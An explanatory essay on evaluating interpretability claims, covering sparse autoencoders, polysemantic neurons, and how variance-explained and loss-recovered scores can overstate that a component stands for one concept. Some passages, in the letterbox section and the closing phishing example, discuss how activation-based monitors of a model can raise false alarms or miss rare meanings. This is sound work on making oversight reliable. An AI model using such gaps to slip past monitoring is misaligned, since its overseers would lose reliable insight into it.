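# Variance explained and single concepts: how to evaluate claims that a part of a neural network is interpretable

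## Components, readouts and two different claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains neural networks' behaviour in terms of their internal workings. Training sets a network's numerical weights automatically, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the parts do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as breaking the network into components, proposing what each component does, and testing the proposal.

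A typical result is a claim about one component, for instance that it responds to legal language. Researchers often support such a claim with variance explained, the share of the variation in the component's activity or output that a description or reconstruction accounts for. A high share is good evidence that the description predicts the component, but the claim that the component stands for a single concept is a separate one. The two claims are easy to confuse because we would expect a component with one clear meaning to be predictable.

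### The residual stream and the neuron

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is the residual stream, an idea that Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. The model then multiplies the final vector by a matrix, called the unembedding, to get a score for every token that might come next.

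The shared stream also lets one layer pass information to another. In two language models, *Talking Heads* found early layers that write information into small subspaces of the stream and later layers that read it from there.

A standard layer has two halves. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, and its hidden units are the neurons. In the simplest design a neuron multiplies the residual vector $x$ by a set of input weights, adds a constant, and treats any negative result as zero:

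$$a = \max(0,\; w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b)$$

The number $a$ is the neuron's activation. When $a$ is zero, the neuron contributes nothing. When $a$ is positive, the neuron "fires" and adds $a \cdot w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, where $w_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's output vector. Training fixes this vector, so the input text changes only how much of it the neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the stream to shift a model's behaviour.

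Many recent models use a gated version with two sets of input weights. One common form is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

where SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero when its input is strongly negative. The first factor acts as the on-off switch and the second supplies size and sign. So a gated neuron can have a negative activation, and in that case it adds its output vector reversed.

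What makes a neuron fire can be quite different from what it then adds to the residual stream. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sorts neurons by comparing the two. Some detect a direction in the stream and add more of it, some detect a direction and remove it, and some write a direction unrelated to the one they detect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in a passage about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a passage about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs look unrelated, but it adds the word "John" in both passages.

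### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers have found many neurons that respond to more than one recognisable thing, and call them polysemantic. If every neuron responded to only one, understanding a network would largely be a matter of cataloguing what each neuron responds to.

The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They argued that it responded to each of these separately rather than to a visual property that cats and cars share. Their evidence came from feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an image step by step until the neuron fires strongly. The resulting images contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no apparent common element.

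Cammarata, who signed that verdict, now calls its canonical examples errors in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), as part of a wider claim that most neurons in modern language models are legible. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the new reading is that the neuron responded to a V shape found in both cats and cars. This can be tested, since the neuron should then also respond to Vs that belong to neither. The new reading also illustrates a point made in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), that the same neuron may count as having one meaning or several depending on what one accepts as a single concept.

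The second example comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which studied a very small language model with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. One of those neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask a server for a page) and Korean text. This example is harder to explain away because these inputs have no obvious common feature like the V shape.

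Mixed neurons cause much more trouble in combination than individually. Researchers want to explain behaviour by following connections from neuron to neuron, but Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which can't be examined one at a time.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

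For several years, the leading explanation for why training produces such neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Overlap between directions causes errors only when the concepts occur together, which is rare because most concepts are absent from most inputs. Olah and colleagues proposed the idea after tracing a car detector in InceptionV1 whose signal seemed to be spread, one layer later, across neurons that mainly detected dogs.

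Superposition is one explanation for the observation that neurons are polysemantic, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.7. Because this loss is lower, training favours the neuron with two meanings.

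Researchers still disagree about the hypothesis. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) take it as their starting point in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not among the neurons.

Whatever its final standing, superposition changed what people studied. If concepts are directions and there are more of them than neurons, then the thing to do is to search for the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns to rebuild each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large stock:

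$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction the SAE has learned, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that direction is present in $x$, and $b$ is a constant offset. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the strengths, and the second half, the decoder, holds the directions. Each learned unit is called an SAE latent. Many papers call it a feature, but as Sharkey and colleagues note, "feature" has several other meanings, and "latent" is less ambiguous.

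One term in the SAE's training objective penalises the squared difference between $x$ and the rebuilt version, and another penalises the total strength of the active latents, which keeps most of them at zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind on 8 billion activation vectors from their 512-neuron layer, with anything from 512 to 131,072 latents, and looked closely at one set of 4,096. They judged the latents much easier to interpret than the neurons. However, the objective doesn't measure interpretability. The hope is that latents with one meaning each will be the best way to rebuild $x$ accurately with few active latents, but researchers still have to check whether each latent has a single meaning.

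Researchers are again considering neurons as components to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE latents. People use both kinds of component and make the same kinds of claim about them, so the same standards of evidence should apply to both.

### What a readout is

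A readout is a method for translating a component's activation, which is a number, or its output vector, which is a list of numbers, into something a person can understand. Some readouts describe what makes a component fire. The simplest collects the passages that activate the component most strongly, and a person or another language model then describes what they have in common. Other readouts describe the effects of its firing. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to the component's output vector and lists the tokens whose scores would rise. It captures only the vector's direct effect on the next token and misses its effects through later layers. The newer Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is meant to include those effects by averaging a vector's effect on the words the model may say now or later.

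According to Goel, Kauvar and Turner, top activating passages are the standard way to characterise an SAE latent, with the logit lens as a supplement. The choice of readout can determine what a researcher concludes. For example, an automated description of when the "John" neuron activates does not mention John, while a reading of its output immediately shows the name.

### Two claims and a letterbox

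Saying that a readout accounts for most of what a component does is different from saying that the component stands for one concept. The first claim is about how well the readout fits the component, and variance explained is one way to score that fit. The second is about the component alone, and would be true or false even if nobody had built a readout.

Suppose an accountant and a chess club share a letterbox. A neighbour who knows the tax deadlines and the club's fixture list forecasts how many letters will arrive each day, and is nearly always right. The forecast accounts for almost all the variation in the daily count, but the box still has two unrelated users. Better forecasting wouldn't change that, since the forecast is good precisely because it takes both users into account. If the club moved out and the neighbour had never heard of tax deadlines, the forecast would be poor even though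 the box had only one user.

The forecast is enough for many purposes. Someone who wants to compress a layer's activations, or substitute an approximation that takes less compute, can use mixed components as long as the numbers are accurate. Mixed components cause problems when someone uses the box to measure or block one user's post. A tax inspector who counts letters to judge how busy the accountant is will be misled in the week of a chess tournament. A landlord who seals the box to stop the chess club's post will also stop the accountant's.

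A component whose activation is easy to predict may still be a poor tool for monitoring or editing a model. Suppose an engineer wanted to know when the small model of Bricken and colleagues was processing HTTP requests, and chose a neuron that responds to HTTP requests, Korean text, citations and dialogue. A readout that listed all four might predict the neuron's activation very well, but an alarm based on the neuron would still go off for Korean text. If the engineer then switched the neuron off to make the model worse at HTTP requests, the model's handling of citations and dialogue could suffer too, and a test that covered only HTTP requests would not reveal it.

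Such uses are becoming more pressing. Developers have relied heavily on reading what a model writes as it reasons, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model writes less, a monitor has to depend more on its internal activations, and on someone having correctly understood what they represent.

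Early results with neurons in this role are encouraging. In open-weight models, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by their top passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons can be useful in these ways without proof that each has one meaning. But a detection test measures only how well a neuron separates harmful text from the other text in the test set. A neuron with a second, unrelated meaning can pass easily if that meaning doesn't come up in the test set, then raise false alarms when it comes up in deployment.

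## How variance explained is calculated, and how the choices change the score

Variance explained compares the size of a reconstruction's errors with how much the target varied to begin with. Suppose a text gives activation vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, one per token, with mean $\bar{x}$, and a readout rebuilds each $x_n$ as $\hat{x}_n$. The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, is the total squared error divided by the total squared distance from the mean:

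$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert x_n - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Variance explained is $1 - \text{FVU}$. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that returns the mean for every token scores 0%. A reconstruction worse than the mean has an FVU above one, so its score is negative. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports publicly released SAEs with negative scores.

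For an SAE, the usual target is a layer's activations. The target can also be one neuron's activation over a text. Each $x_n$ is then a single number, and the readout might be a person or a language model predicting that number from a written description. A third possible target is a neuron's output vector $w$, which Shone and Dunlap read with the J-lens. Since this vector is the same at every token, the natural score is the share of its squared length that a reconstruction $\hat{w}$ captures:

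$$1 - \frac{\lVert w - \hat{w} \rVert^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

A score for one target is weak evidence about the others. An SAE can explain 95% of a layer's variance and still reconstruct a particular neuron badly if that neuron contributes little to the layer's total variance. A score for a neuron's output vector gives no information about when the neuron fires.

### Pooled errors and averaged ratios

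The first formula adds up the errors over all tokens and then divides. Some software divides first, token by token, and then averages the ratios:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_n \frac{\lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\lVert x_n - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

The two formulas can give very different scores. In an invented text of two tokens, the first token lies at a squared distance of 100 from the mean, and its reconstruction has a squared error of 1. The second lies at a squared distance of 1, with an error of 0.5. Pooling the tokens gives an FVU of 1.5/101, so the reconstruction explains 98.5% of the variance. Averaging the separate ratios, 0.01 and 0.5, gives an FVU of 0.255, so the reconstruction explains 74.5%.

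Pooling lets the token far from the mean dominate the score. Averaging counts both tokens equally, but a token very close to the mean can then produce an enormous ratio because its denominator is close to zero.

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, posted publicly about the discrepancy after it spoiled one of his comparisons. He had scored a reconstruction with the pooled formula and compared the score with published ones from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a standard suite of tests for SAEs, but the results made no sense. From his reading of the code, SAEBench and SAELens, a software library for SAEs, both averaged the ratios. He thinks the pooled formula is the sensible one, and couldn't find a natural quantity that the averaged ratio corresponds to.

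Across the SAEs Heimersheim checked within one layer, the two scores were roughly proportional, so the choice of formula makes little difference to a ranking as long as every SAE is scored with the same one. But the ratio between the scores differed from layer to layer, so there is no fixed conversion between them. Heimersheim contacted SAEBench's developers about changing the calculation or offering both versions, and expected to do the same for SAELens. Scores from the same tool at different times may therefore not be comparable.

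His own experiment shows how much the choice of formula can change the result. He was testing whether the high scores of SAEs are evidence that activations are sums of a few meaningful directions. For comparison, he sorted the activations of a small model, Pythia-70M, into thousands of clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. This is roughly equivalent to an SAE with only one active latent per token. At first, clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with more than 100 active latents could match. When he used the same formula for every method, clustering explained 72–87%, about as much as basic SAEs and clearly less than better ones. He concluded that the corrected result was not evidence for or against SAEs.

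### The mean, offsets and correlation

Heimersheim had also forgotten to subtract the mean, but judged that this mattered much less than the choice of formula. It matters more when the average activation is far from zero. The activations' squared distance from zero is then much larger than their squared distance from the mean, and a formula that uses distance from zero gives a reconstruction a higher score for getting the average right.

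Other variants are lenient because they ignore certain kinds of error. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error in the numerator instead of the squared error. An error that is the same everywhere has no variance, so this score does not penalize a constant offset. Squared correlation, a common score when the target is a single number per token, ignores constant offsets too, along with errors in scale and sign.

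Suppose a neuron's activations on three tokens are 9, 10 and 11. The scores for four invented reconstructions are:

| Reconstruction | Variance explained | Without subtracting the mean | Using the variance of the error | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 0% | 99.3% | 0% | undefined |
| 11, 12, 13 | −500% | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 8, 10, 12 | 0% | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |
| 11, 10, 9 | −300% | 97.4% | −300% | 100% |

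The last reconstruction rises when the neuron's activation falls, but its squared correlation is still 1. Squared correlation equals the variance explained after applying the best offset and scale factor to the predictions, so it is never lower than the variance explained by the original predictions.

That leniency is reasonable when a person rates each token from 0 to 10, since those ratings aren't in the same units as the activations. It is a mistake when the reconstruction will be put back into the model, where size and sign matter. A squared correlation of 0.8 shows that the readout tracks the neuron, but not that the readout could replace it.

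### A few very large dimensions

Variance is calculated from squared distances from the mean, so a few very large values can account for almost all of it. Language models regularly produce such values. Delisle and Tan study "massive activations", which are unusually large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream at a few token positions. Early MLP layers produce them, and they cause attention in later layers to concentrate on those tokens.

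In the middle layers of ten language models, Delisle and Tan found that 70–99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. This was the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. Their SAEs rebuilt that direction almost perfectly, so nearly all the error lay elsewhere. If $w_1$ is the direction's share of the variance, then

$$\frac{\text{FVU outside the direction}}{\text{total FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

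When the share is 90%, the true error on everything else is ten times the error implied by the headline figure. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in every model measured.

In the worst case, Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Only about 0.11% of the total variance lay outside that direction, so missing a third of it lowered the score by about 0.04 percentage points.

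An inflated score can also rank SAEs in the wrong order. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on Qwen activations after whitening, a rescaling that evens out how much the different directions vary. Compared with a standard SAE, whitening reduced the error outside the main direction by 39% but raised the total error to 2.4 times as much. Choosing by total variance explained alone would therefore have meant rejecting the SAE that better reconstructed most of what the layer represents.

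Preprocessing can remove most of the distortion. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 centre and normalise each token's activation before encoding it. For one of these SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the main direction was 10.9 times the total error on the original activations, but 1.03 times on the normalised ones. For Qwen Scope, a released set of SAEs, dropping the most extreme activations (about 0.8%) reduced the ratio from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03.

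Dropping only the first token of each text is a simpler fix, but it doesn't work for every model. It cut the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

The model relies on the dominant direction to direct attention, so it would be wrong to treat it as junk. Delisle and Tan remove the direction before training the SAE, then add it back exactly to the output. This reduced the error on everything else by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model.

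### How many entries the readout may use

A sparse readout rebuilds a vector from a limited number of dictionary entries, such as SAE latents or word directions. The limit is usually written $k$. A TopK SAE uses only the $k$ most strongly active latents at each token. Other SAEs have no fixed limit, so researchers report the average number of active latents per token, written $L_0$.

Allowing more entries cannot worsen the best available fit, because the readout can set the extra weights to zero. In a space of $n$ dimensions, any $n$ linearly independent directions can reconstruct every vector perfectly, regardless of what those directions represent.

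Heimersheim's logs show the score climbing in a version of his clustering test that first used some number of principal components and then clustered what remained. The model's residual stream has 512 dimensions, and he kept the total number of clusters and components at 4,096.

| Principal components allowed | Variance explained, layer 3 | Variance explained, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 72.5% |
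| 100 | 94.1% | 86.0% |
| 200 | 96.4% | 91.4% |
| 500 | 99.98% | 99.96% |

A score of 86% could therefore mean that one component and a cluster centre were enough, or that the readout needed 100 components, depending on the layer. The near-perfect scores in the last row are to be expected, because 500 components span nearly the whole space.

A larger dictionary can also raise the score. With a single cluster centre per token, going from 4,096 to 16,384 clusters raised Heimersheim's score from 85.7% to 87.4% in layer 3 and from 72.0% to 75.1% in layer 4. Karvonen and colleagues note that an SAE with infinitely many latents could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time. It could hold a separate entry for every activation, and nobody would learn anything about the model from it.

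A readout that describes a neuron's output vector as a combination of $k$ words chooses the best $k$ from a vocabulary of many thousands, so some of the fit comes from having so many candidates. Repeating the fit with random dictionaries of the same size can show how much.

### Loss recovered

A direction with little variance can affect the model's output more than one with a lot of variance. Loss recovered accounts for this by measuring how reconstruction errors affect the model's predictions. The researcher runs the model on a text, replaces a layer's activations with their reconstruction, and lets the rest of the model continue. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, which is the average negative log probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better.

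To turn the result into a percentage, researchers need a loss that counts as 0%. The common choice is the loss after setting the activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.4 and the loss with zeros is 12. The reconstruction recovers 9.6 of the 10 points of loss that zeroing adds, or 96%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical of the residual stream. Setting the stream to zero halfway through a model wipes out everything the earlier layers computed, so the predictions become useless and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. A separate, much weaker language model with a loss of 3.0 would score 90% on this scale.

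A baseline that raises the loss less gives a lower score. If replacing the activations with their mean gave a loss of 6, the same reconstruction would recover 90% rather than 96%. Researchers have kept the zero baseline partly for continuity with earlier results and partly because a mean baseline requires them to say which text they averaged over.

The zero baseline also gives very different SAEs similar scores near the top of the scale. In one set of SAEs in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the average number of active latents ranged from 1,924 down to 107, while loss recovered fell only from 99.7% to 97.9%. The unrecovered part grew about sevenfold, from 0.3% to 2.1%.

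The score for a single neuron also depends on what counts as 100%. Tigges and colleagues had a language model simulate neurons' activations from written descriptions, then tested how much of the damage from ablating a neuron the simulated values could undo. They report 73% for the range where the neuron fires strongly. This is a percentage of the most damage they considered restorable, so the percentage of the total damage is lower if some of the damage was not considered restorable.

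### Converting the loss into training compute

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argues that any linear scale for the loss is misleading. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because a model learns the easy predictions early in training and needs far more compute for each later improvement. If an SAE captured only half of a model's features, or a tenth of them, the loss might still rise by only a fraction of a unit. Bushnaq considers loss recovered the worst way to report this rise, since readers can't convert the score back to a loss without the original and baseline losses, which papers don't always give.

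He suggests using scaling curves, which relate a model's loss to its training compute, to find how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. He would report that amount as a share of the original model's training compute. In the example above, if each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.1 in the relevant range, the rise from 2.0 to 2.4 corresponds to four fewer doublings. The model with the reconstruction then performs like one trained with a sixteenth of the compute, or about 6%, even though the reconstruction recovers 96% of the loss.

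Real SAEs gave similar figures when Bushnaq made the argument. The best result he knew of came from an SAE with 16 million latents that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. With this SAE inserted, the model performed like one trained with about 10% of the compute. He guessed that most SAEs would score between 1% and 10%, or lower. These figures are for one SAE in one layer, but tracing a computation through a model means inserting SAEs in several layers at once.

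Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI work on the GPT-4 SAE, agreed. He said that loss recovered with a zero baseline is wonky and gives misleadingly big numbers. Neel Nanda, one of SAEBench's authors, accepted the point but doubted the conversion was practical, because it is hard to find the right scaling curve for a given model. He usually reports the plain increase in loss. He also suspects that SAEs can be useful even if they reduce effective compute by a lot, and would rather judge them by how well they work on practical tasks.

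I think Bushnaq's argument succeeds against the percentage, and Nanda's reservation explains why the plain increase in loss is the more workable replacement.

 A reader who knows that the loss rose from 2.0 to 2.4 can apply any baseline or scaling curve later.

Loss also misses some effects of the reconstruction, because it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. KL divergence compares all the next-token probabilities with and without the reconstruction, so it also measures changes among the other tokens. Whether those changes should count is debatable, since some may be noise that nobody needs to explain.

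### What recent evaluations report

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 still use a mix of these measures. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports loss recovered against a zero baseline, as SAEBench does. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports FVU with $k$ fixed at 64, along with cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their length. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) states that its variance explained uses totals centred on the mean. Delisle and Tan report the plain increase in loss, as well as FVU with and without the dominant direction.

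Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE, and SAEBench combines loss recovered with seven other metrics. Some of these test whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept, and others test whether a researcher can change one concept without disturbing the rest. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of different sizes, did slightly worse than other designs on reconstruction but much better at keeping concepts apart.

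However, the additional metrics have turned out to be noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four deliberately different SAEs and scored each at 28 points during training. None of the metrics he audited separated the SAEs as clearly and steadily as plain squared error. When he compared four similar SAEs, training each from three random starting points, only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. This is a practical reason to keep reporting reconstruction scores, although Chanin also points out that a metric can distinguish SAEs clearly and steadily while measuring the wrong thing.

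## Why a high score does not show a single concept

A researcher can pool the errors, subtract the mean, deal with the dominant directions and still get a high score for a component with several unrelated meanings. This can happen in four ways.

### Shares of variance add up

Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be directions of length one, at right angles to each other, that stand for three unrelated concepts, say chess, tax law and volcanoes. Here are two invented output vectors:

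$$w_1 = 0.70a + 0.70b + 0.14c \qquad\qquad w_2 = 0.99a + 0.14c$$

Because the directions are perpendicular, the squared length of each vector is the sum of its squared coefficients. This is 0.49 + 0.49 + 0.02 for $w_1$ and 0.98 + 0.02 for $w_2$, so both equal 1. A readout that describes $w_1$ as "chess and tax law" misses only the 0.02 for volcanoes, so it explains 98%. A readout that describes $w_2$ as "chess" also explains 98%. The score adds up the shares of all the concepts in the readout, so ten concepts with 9.8% each would also score 98%.

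Two other numbers do separate the vectors. One is the share of the largest concept, which is 49% for $w_1$ and 98% for $w_2$. The other is the participation ratio, which works as an effective number of concepts. If $p_i$ is concept $i$'s share of the squared length, then

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

When $n$ concepts have equal shares, the ratio is exactly $n$. It is best to give both numbers, since very different mixtures can have the same ratio, as the last row of this invented table shows:

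| Shares of the squared length | Largest share | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 49%, 49%, 2% | 49% | 2.1 |
| 98%, 2% | 98% | 1.0 |
| 70%, and thirty concepts with 1% each | 70% | 2.0 |

Shone and Dunlap found that a real neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once, as $w_1$ does, in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Limiting the readout to one dictionary entry solves the problem only if the dictionary lists chess and tax law separately. In that case, chess alone explains only 49% of $w_1$. If the dictionary contains the mixed direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, that single entry explains 98% of $w_1$. Real dictionaries contain such mixtures. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes an SAE latent that responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and rebuilds its direction from separate latents in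 a much larger SAE.

Neither number is well defined when the concept directions overlap, as they must under superposition. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. Their sum $m$ also has length one and lies halfway between them. If $m$ happens to be the direction for a third concept, the same vector can be described exactly either as that concept alone, with a participation ratio of 1, or as an equal mixture of the other two, with a ratio of 2.

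Even with only two concepts, and so only one way to write the vector, the shares are ambiguous. The squared length of $\alpha a + \beta b$ is

$$\alpha^2 + \beta^2 + 2\alpha\beta\,(a \cdot b)$$

and the last term belongs to both concepts. Take $w = a + b$ with $a \cdot b = 0.6$, which gives a squared length of 3.2. Going by the squared coefficient, the share of $a$ is 1/3.2, or 31%. But the best reconstruction from $a$ alone captures 80% of the squared length, because $a$ also picks up much of $b$. The same is true of $b$, so the two shares add up to 62% by one method and 160% by the other.

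### Rotated axes fit equally well

So far the concept directions were known, but in practice researchers have to find them. They can't determine from a reconstruction score which axes are meaningful.

Suppose $a$ is now the direction for French and $b$ the direction for legal language, and a token in a French contract has the activation $3a + b$ (the numbers are again invented). We could also describe the same plane with the axes $u = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. The same activation is then written as $2.83u + 1.41v$. The first axis now mixes French with legal language, and the second measures how much stronger French is than legal language. Both pairs of axes give the same reconstructions in the plane, so they explain the same variance.

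This holds for any number of dimensions. If $Z$ holds the strengths for each token and the rows of $D$ are the directions, then

$$ZD = (ZT)(T^{-1}D)$$

for every invertible matrix $T$, a fact that *SIMPCA* (2019) gives as the reason why statisticians can rotate principal components at all. Principal component analysis chooses axes by variance, but when several directions have nearly equal variance the choice is close to arbitrary. *The curse of isotropy* (2023) warns that the components may then be rotated versions of more interpretable ones.

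Psychologists had this problem long before SAEs existed. They summarised exam results with a few factors, rotated the factors until they looked meaningful, and gave them names such as "linguistic intelligence". In 1956 Anderson and Rubin proved that every rotation fits equally well if the factors follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which cast doubt on the names. Rotation often helped anyway, and *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) explains why. A cloud of independent variables looks the same from every angle only if the variables are Gaussian. If each factor is usually absent and occasionally strong, the data form streaks along the true axes, and a rotation can line up with them. Rohe and Zeng prove that a variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time is far enough from Gaussian for this to work, provided the factors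 are independent.

An SAE's sparsity penalty relies on the same asymmetry. Suppose a token in a French novel has the activation $3a$. If the latents are $a$ and $b$, the SAE can reconstruct it with one latent at strength 3. If they are $u$ and $v$, the SAE needs both at 2.12 each, for a total of 4.24. The reconstructions are identical, but the penalty is higher for the rotated pair, so training favours $a$ and $b$.

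But sparsity doesn't always settle the matter. If French and legal language always occurred together in the training text, no method could separate them. Sparse descriptions can also be ambiguous when the dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions. The "spark" of a dictionary is the size of the smallest group of its directions in which one can be built from the others. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) quotes the classical result that a description with at most $k$ active entries is unique if the spark is greater than $2k$. The three directions in the earlier example, 120 and 60 degrees apart, have a spark of 3, so a description with one active entry is unique. If two are allowed, $m$ and $a + b$ are both valid descriptions of the same vector.

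Peng and colleagues prove a stronger result for the favourable case. They assume that activations are sums of at most $K$ features from a fixed list, that the directions are well separated, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs in enough variety. Under these assumptions, no dictionary that reconstructs everything exactly can have fewer active entries per input, and any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many for some inputs. However, the theorem is about exact reconstruction, which SAEs on real models never achieve.

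Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that some dictionaries allow two encoders to reconstruct equally accurately while activating different latents on the same inputs. They also trained standard SAEs on Pythia-160M from different random starting points and matched up the latents. The matched directions were fairly similar, with an average cosine of 0.81, but the sets of latents active on a given token overlapped by only 40%. Better reconstruction didn't increase the overlap, which was 38% for the design with the lowest error. The highest overlap, 63%, came from a design with a higher error than the standard one.

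By contrast, on artificial data built from a random sparse dictionary, the design that had given the best reconstruction on Pythia reached almost zero error and an overlap of 99.7%. So sparsity can determine the axes when its assumptions hold, but a high score on a real model is not enough to show that they hold.

### A rare meaning costs little

The third problem would remain even if everyone agreed on the axes. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on 95 tokens of concept A and 5 tokens of concept B, and is silent on the rest of a 10,000-token text. These numbers are invented. The neuron's mean activation is 0.1, so the total squared distance from the mean is

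$$100 \times 9.9^2 + 9{,}900 \times 0.1^2 = 9{,}900$$

A description that mentions only A predicts 10 on the A tokens and 0 everywhere else. It is wrong on the five B tokens, with a squared error of 100 each. The fraction of variance unexplained is 500/9,900, so the description explains about 95% of the variance while missing every occurrence of B.

If the neuron fired on B at strength 5 instead of 10, the score would rise to 98.7%, because halving an activation divides its squared error by four. The score can therefore be high even when the neuron has a second meaning, if that meaning is rare or the neuron fires only weakly on it.

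The score also depends on the text. Here is the same neuron with the same description on four invented texts of 10,000 tokens:

| Tokens of A | Tokens of B | Variance explained by "A" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 50 | 50 | 49% |
| 5 | 95 | 4% |

The neuron is the same in every row. Reading examples by hand has a similar weakness. Someone who reads ten tokens chosen at random from the 100 on which the neuron fires in the second text has a 58% chance of seeing no B.

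Tigges and colleagues report a real neuron of this type, a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. A whole dictionary can also miss rare concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but most designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them frequent ones.

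Whether the missing 5% matters depends on what the description is for. Suppose A is weather reports and B is phishing emails. The missed cases are acceptable if the description is used for compression, but a security team that trusted it would leave this neuron out of its phishing monitor. B's low frequency in ordinary text would not make that omission safe, because attackers choose what they send.

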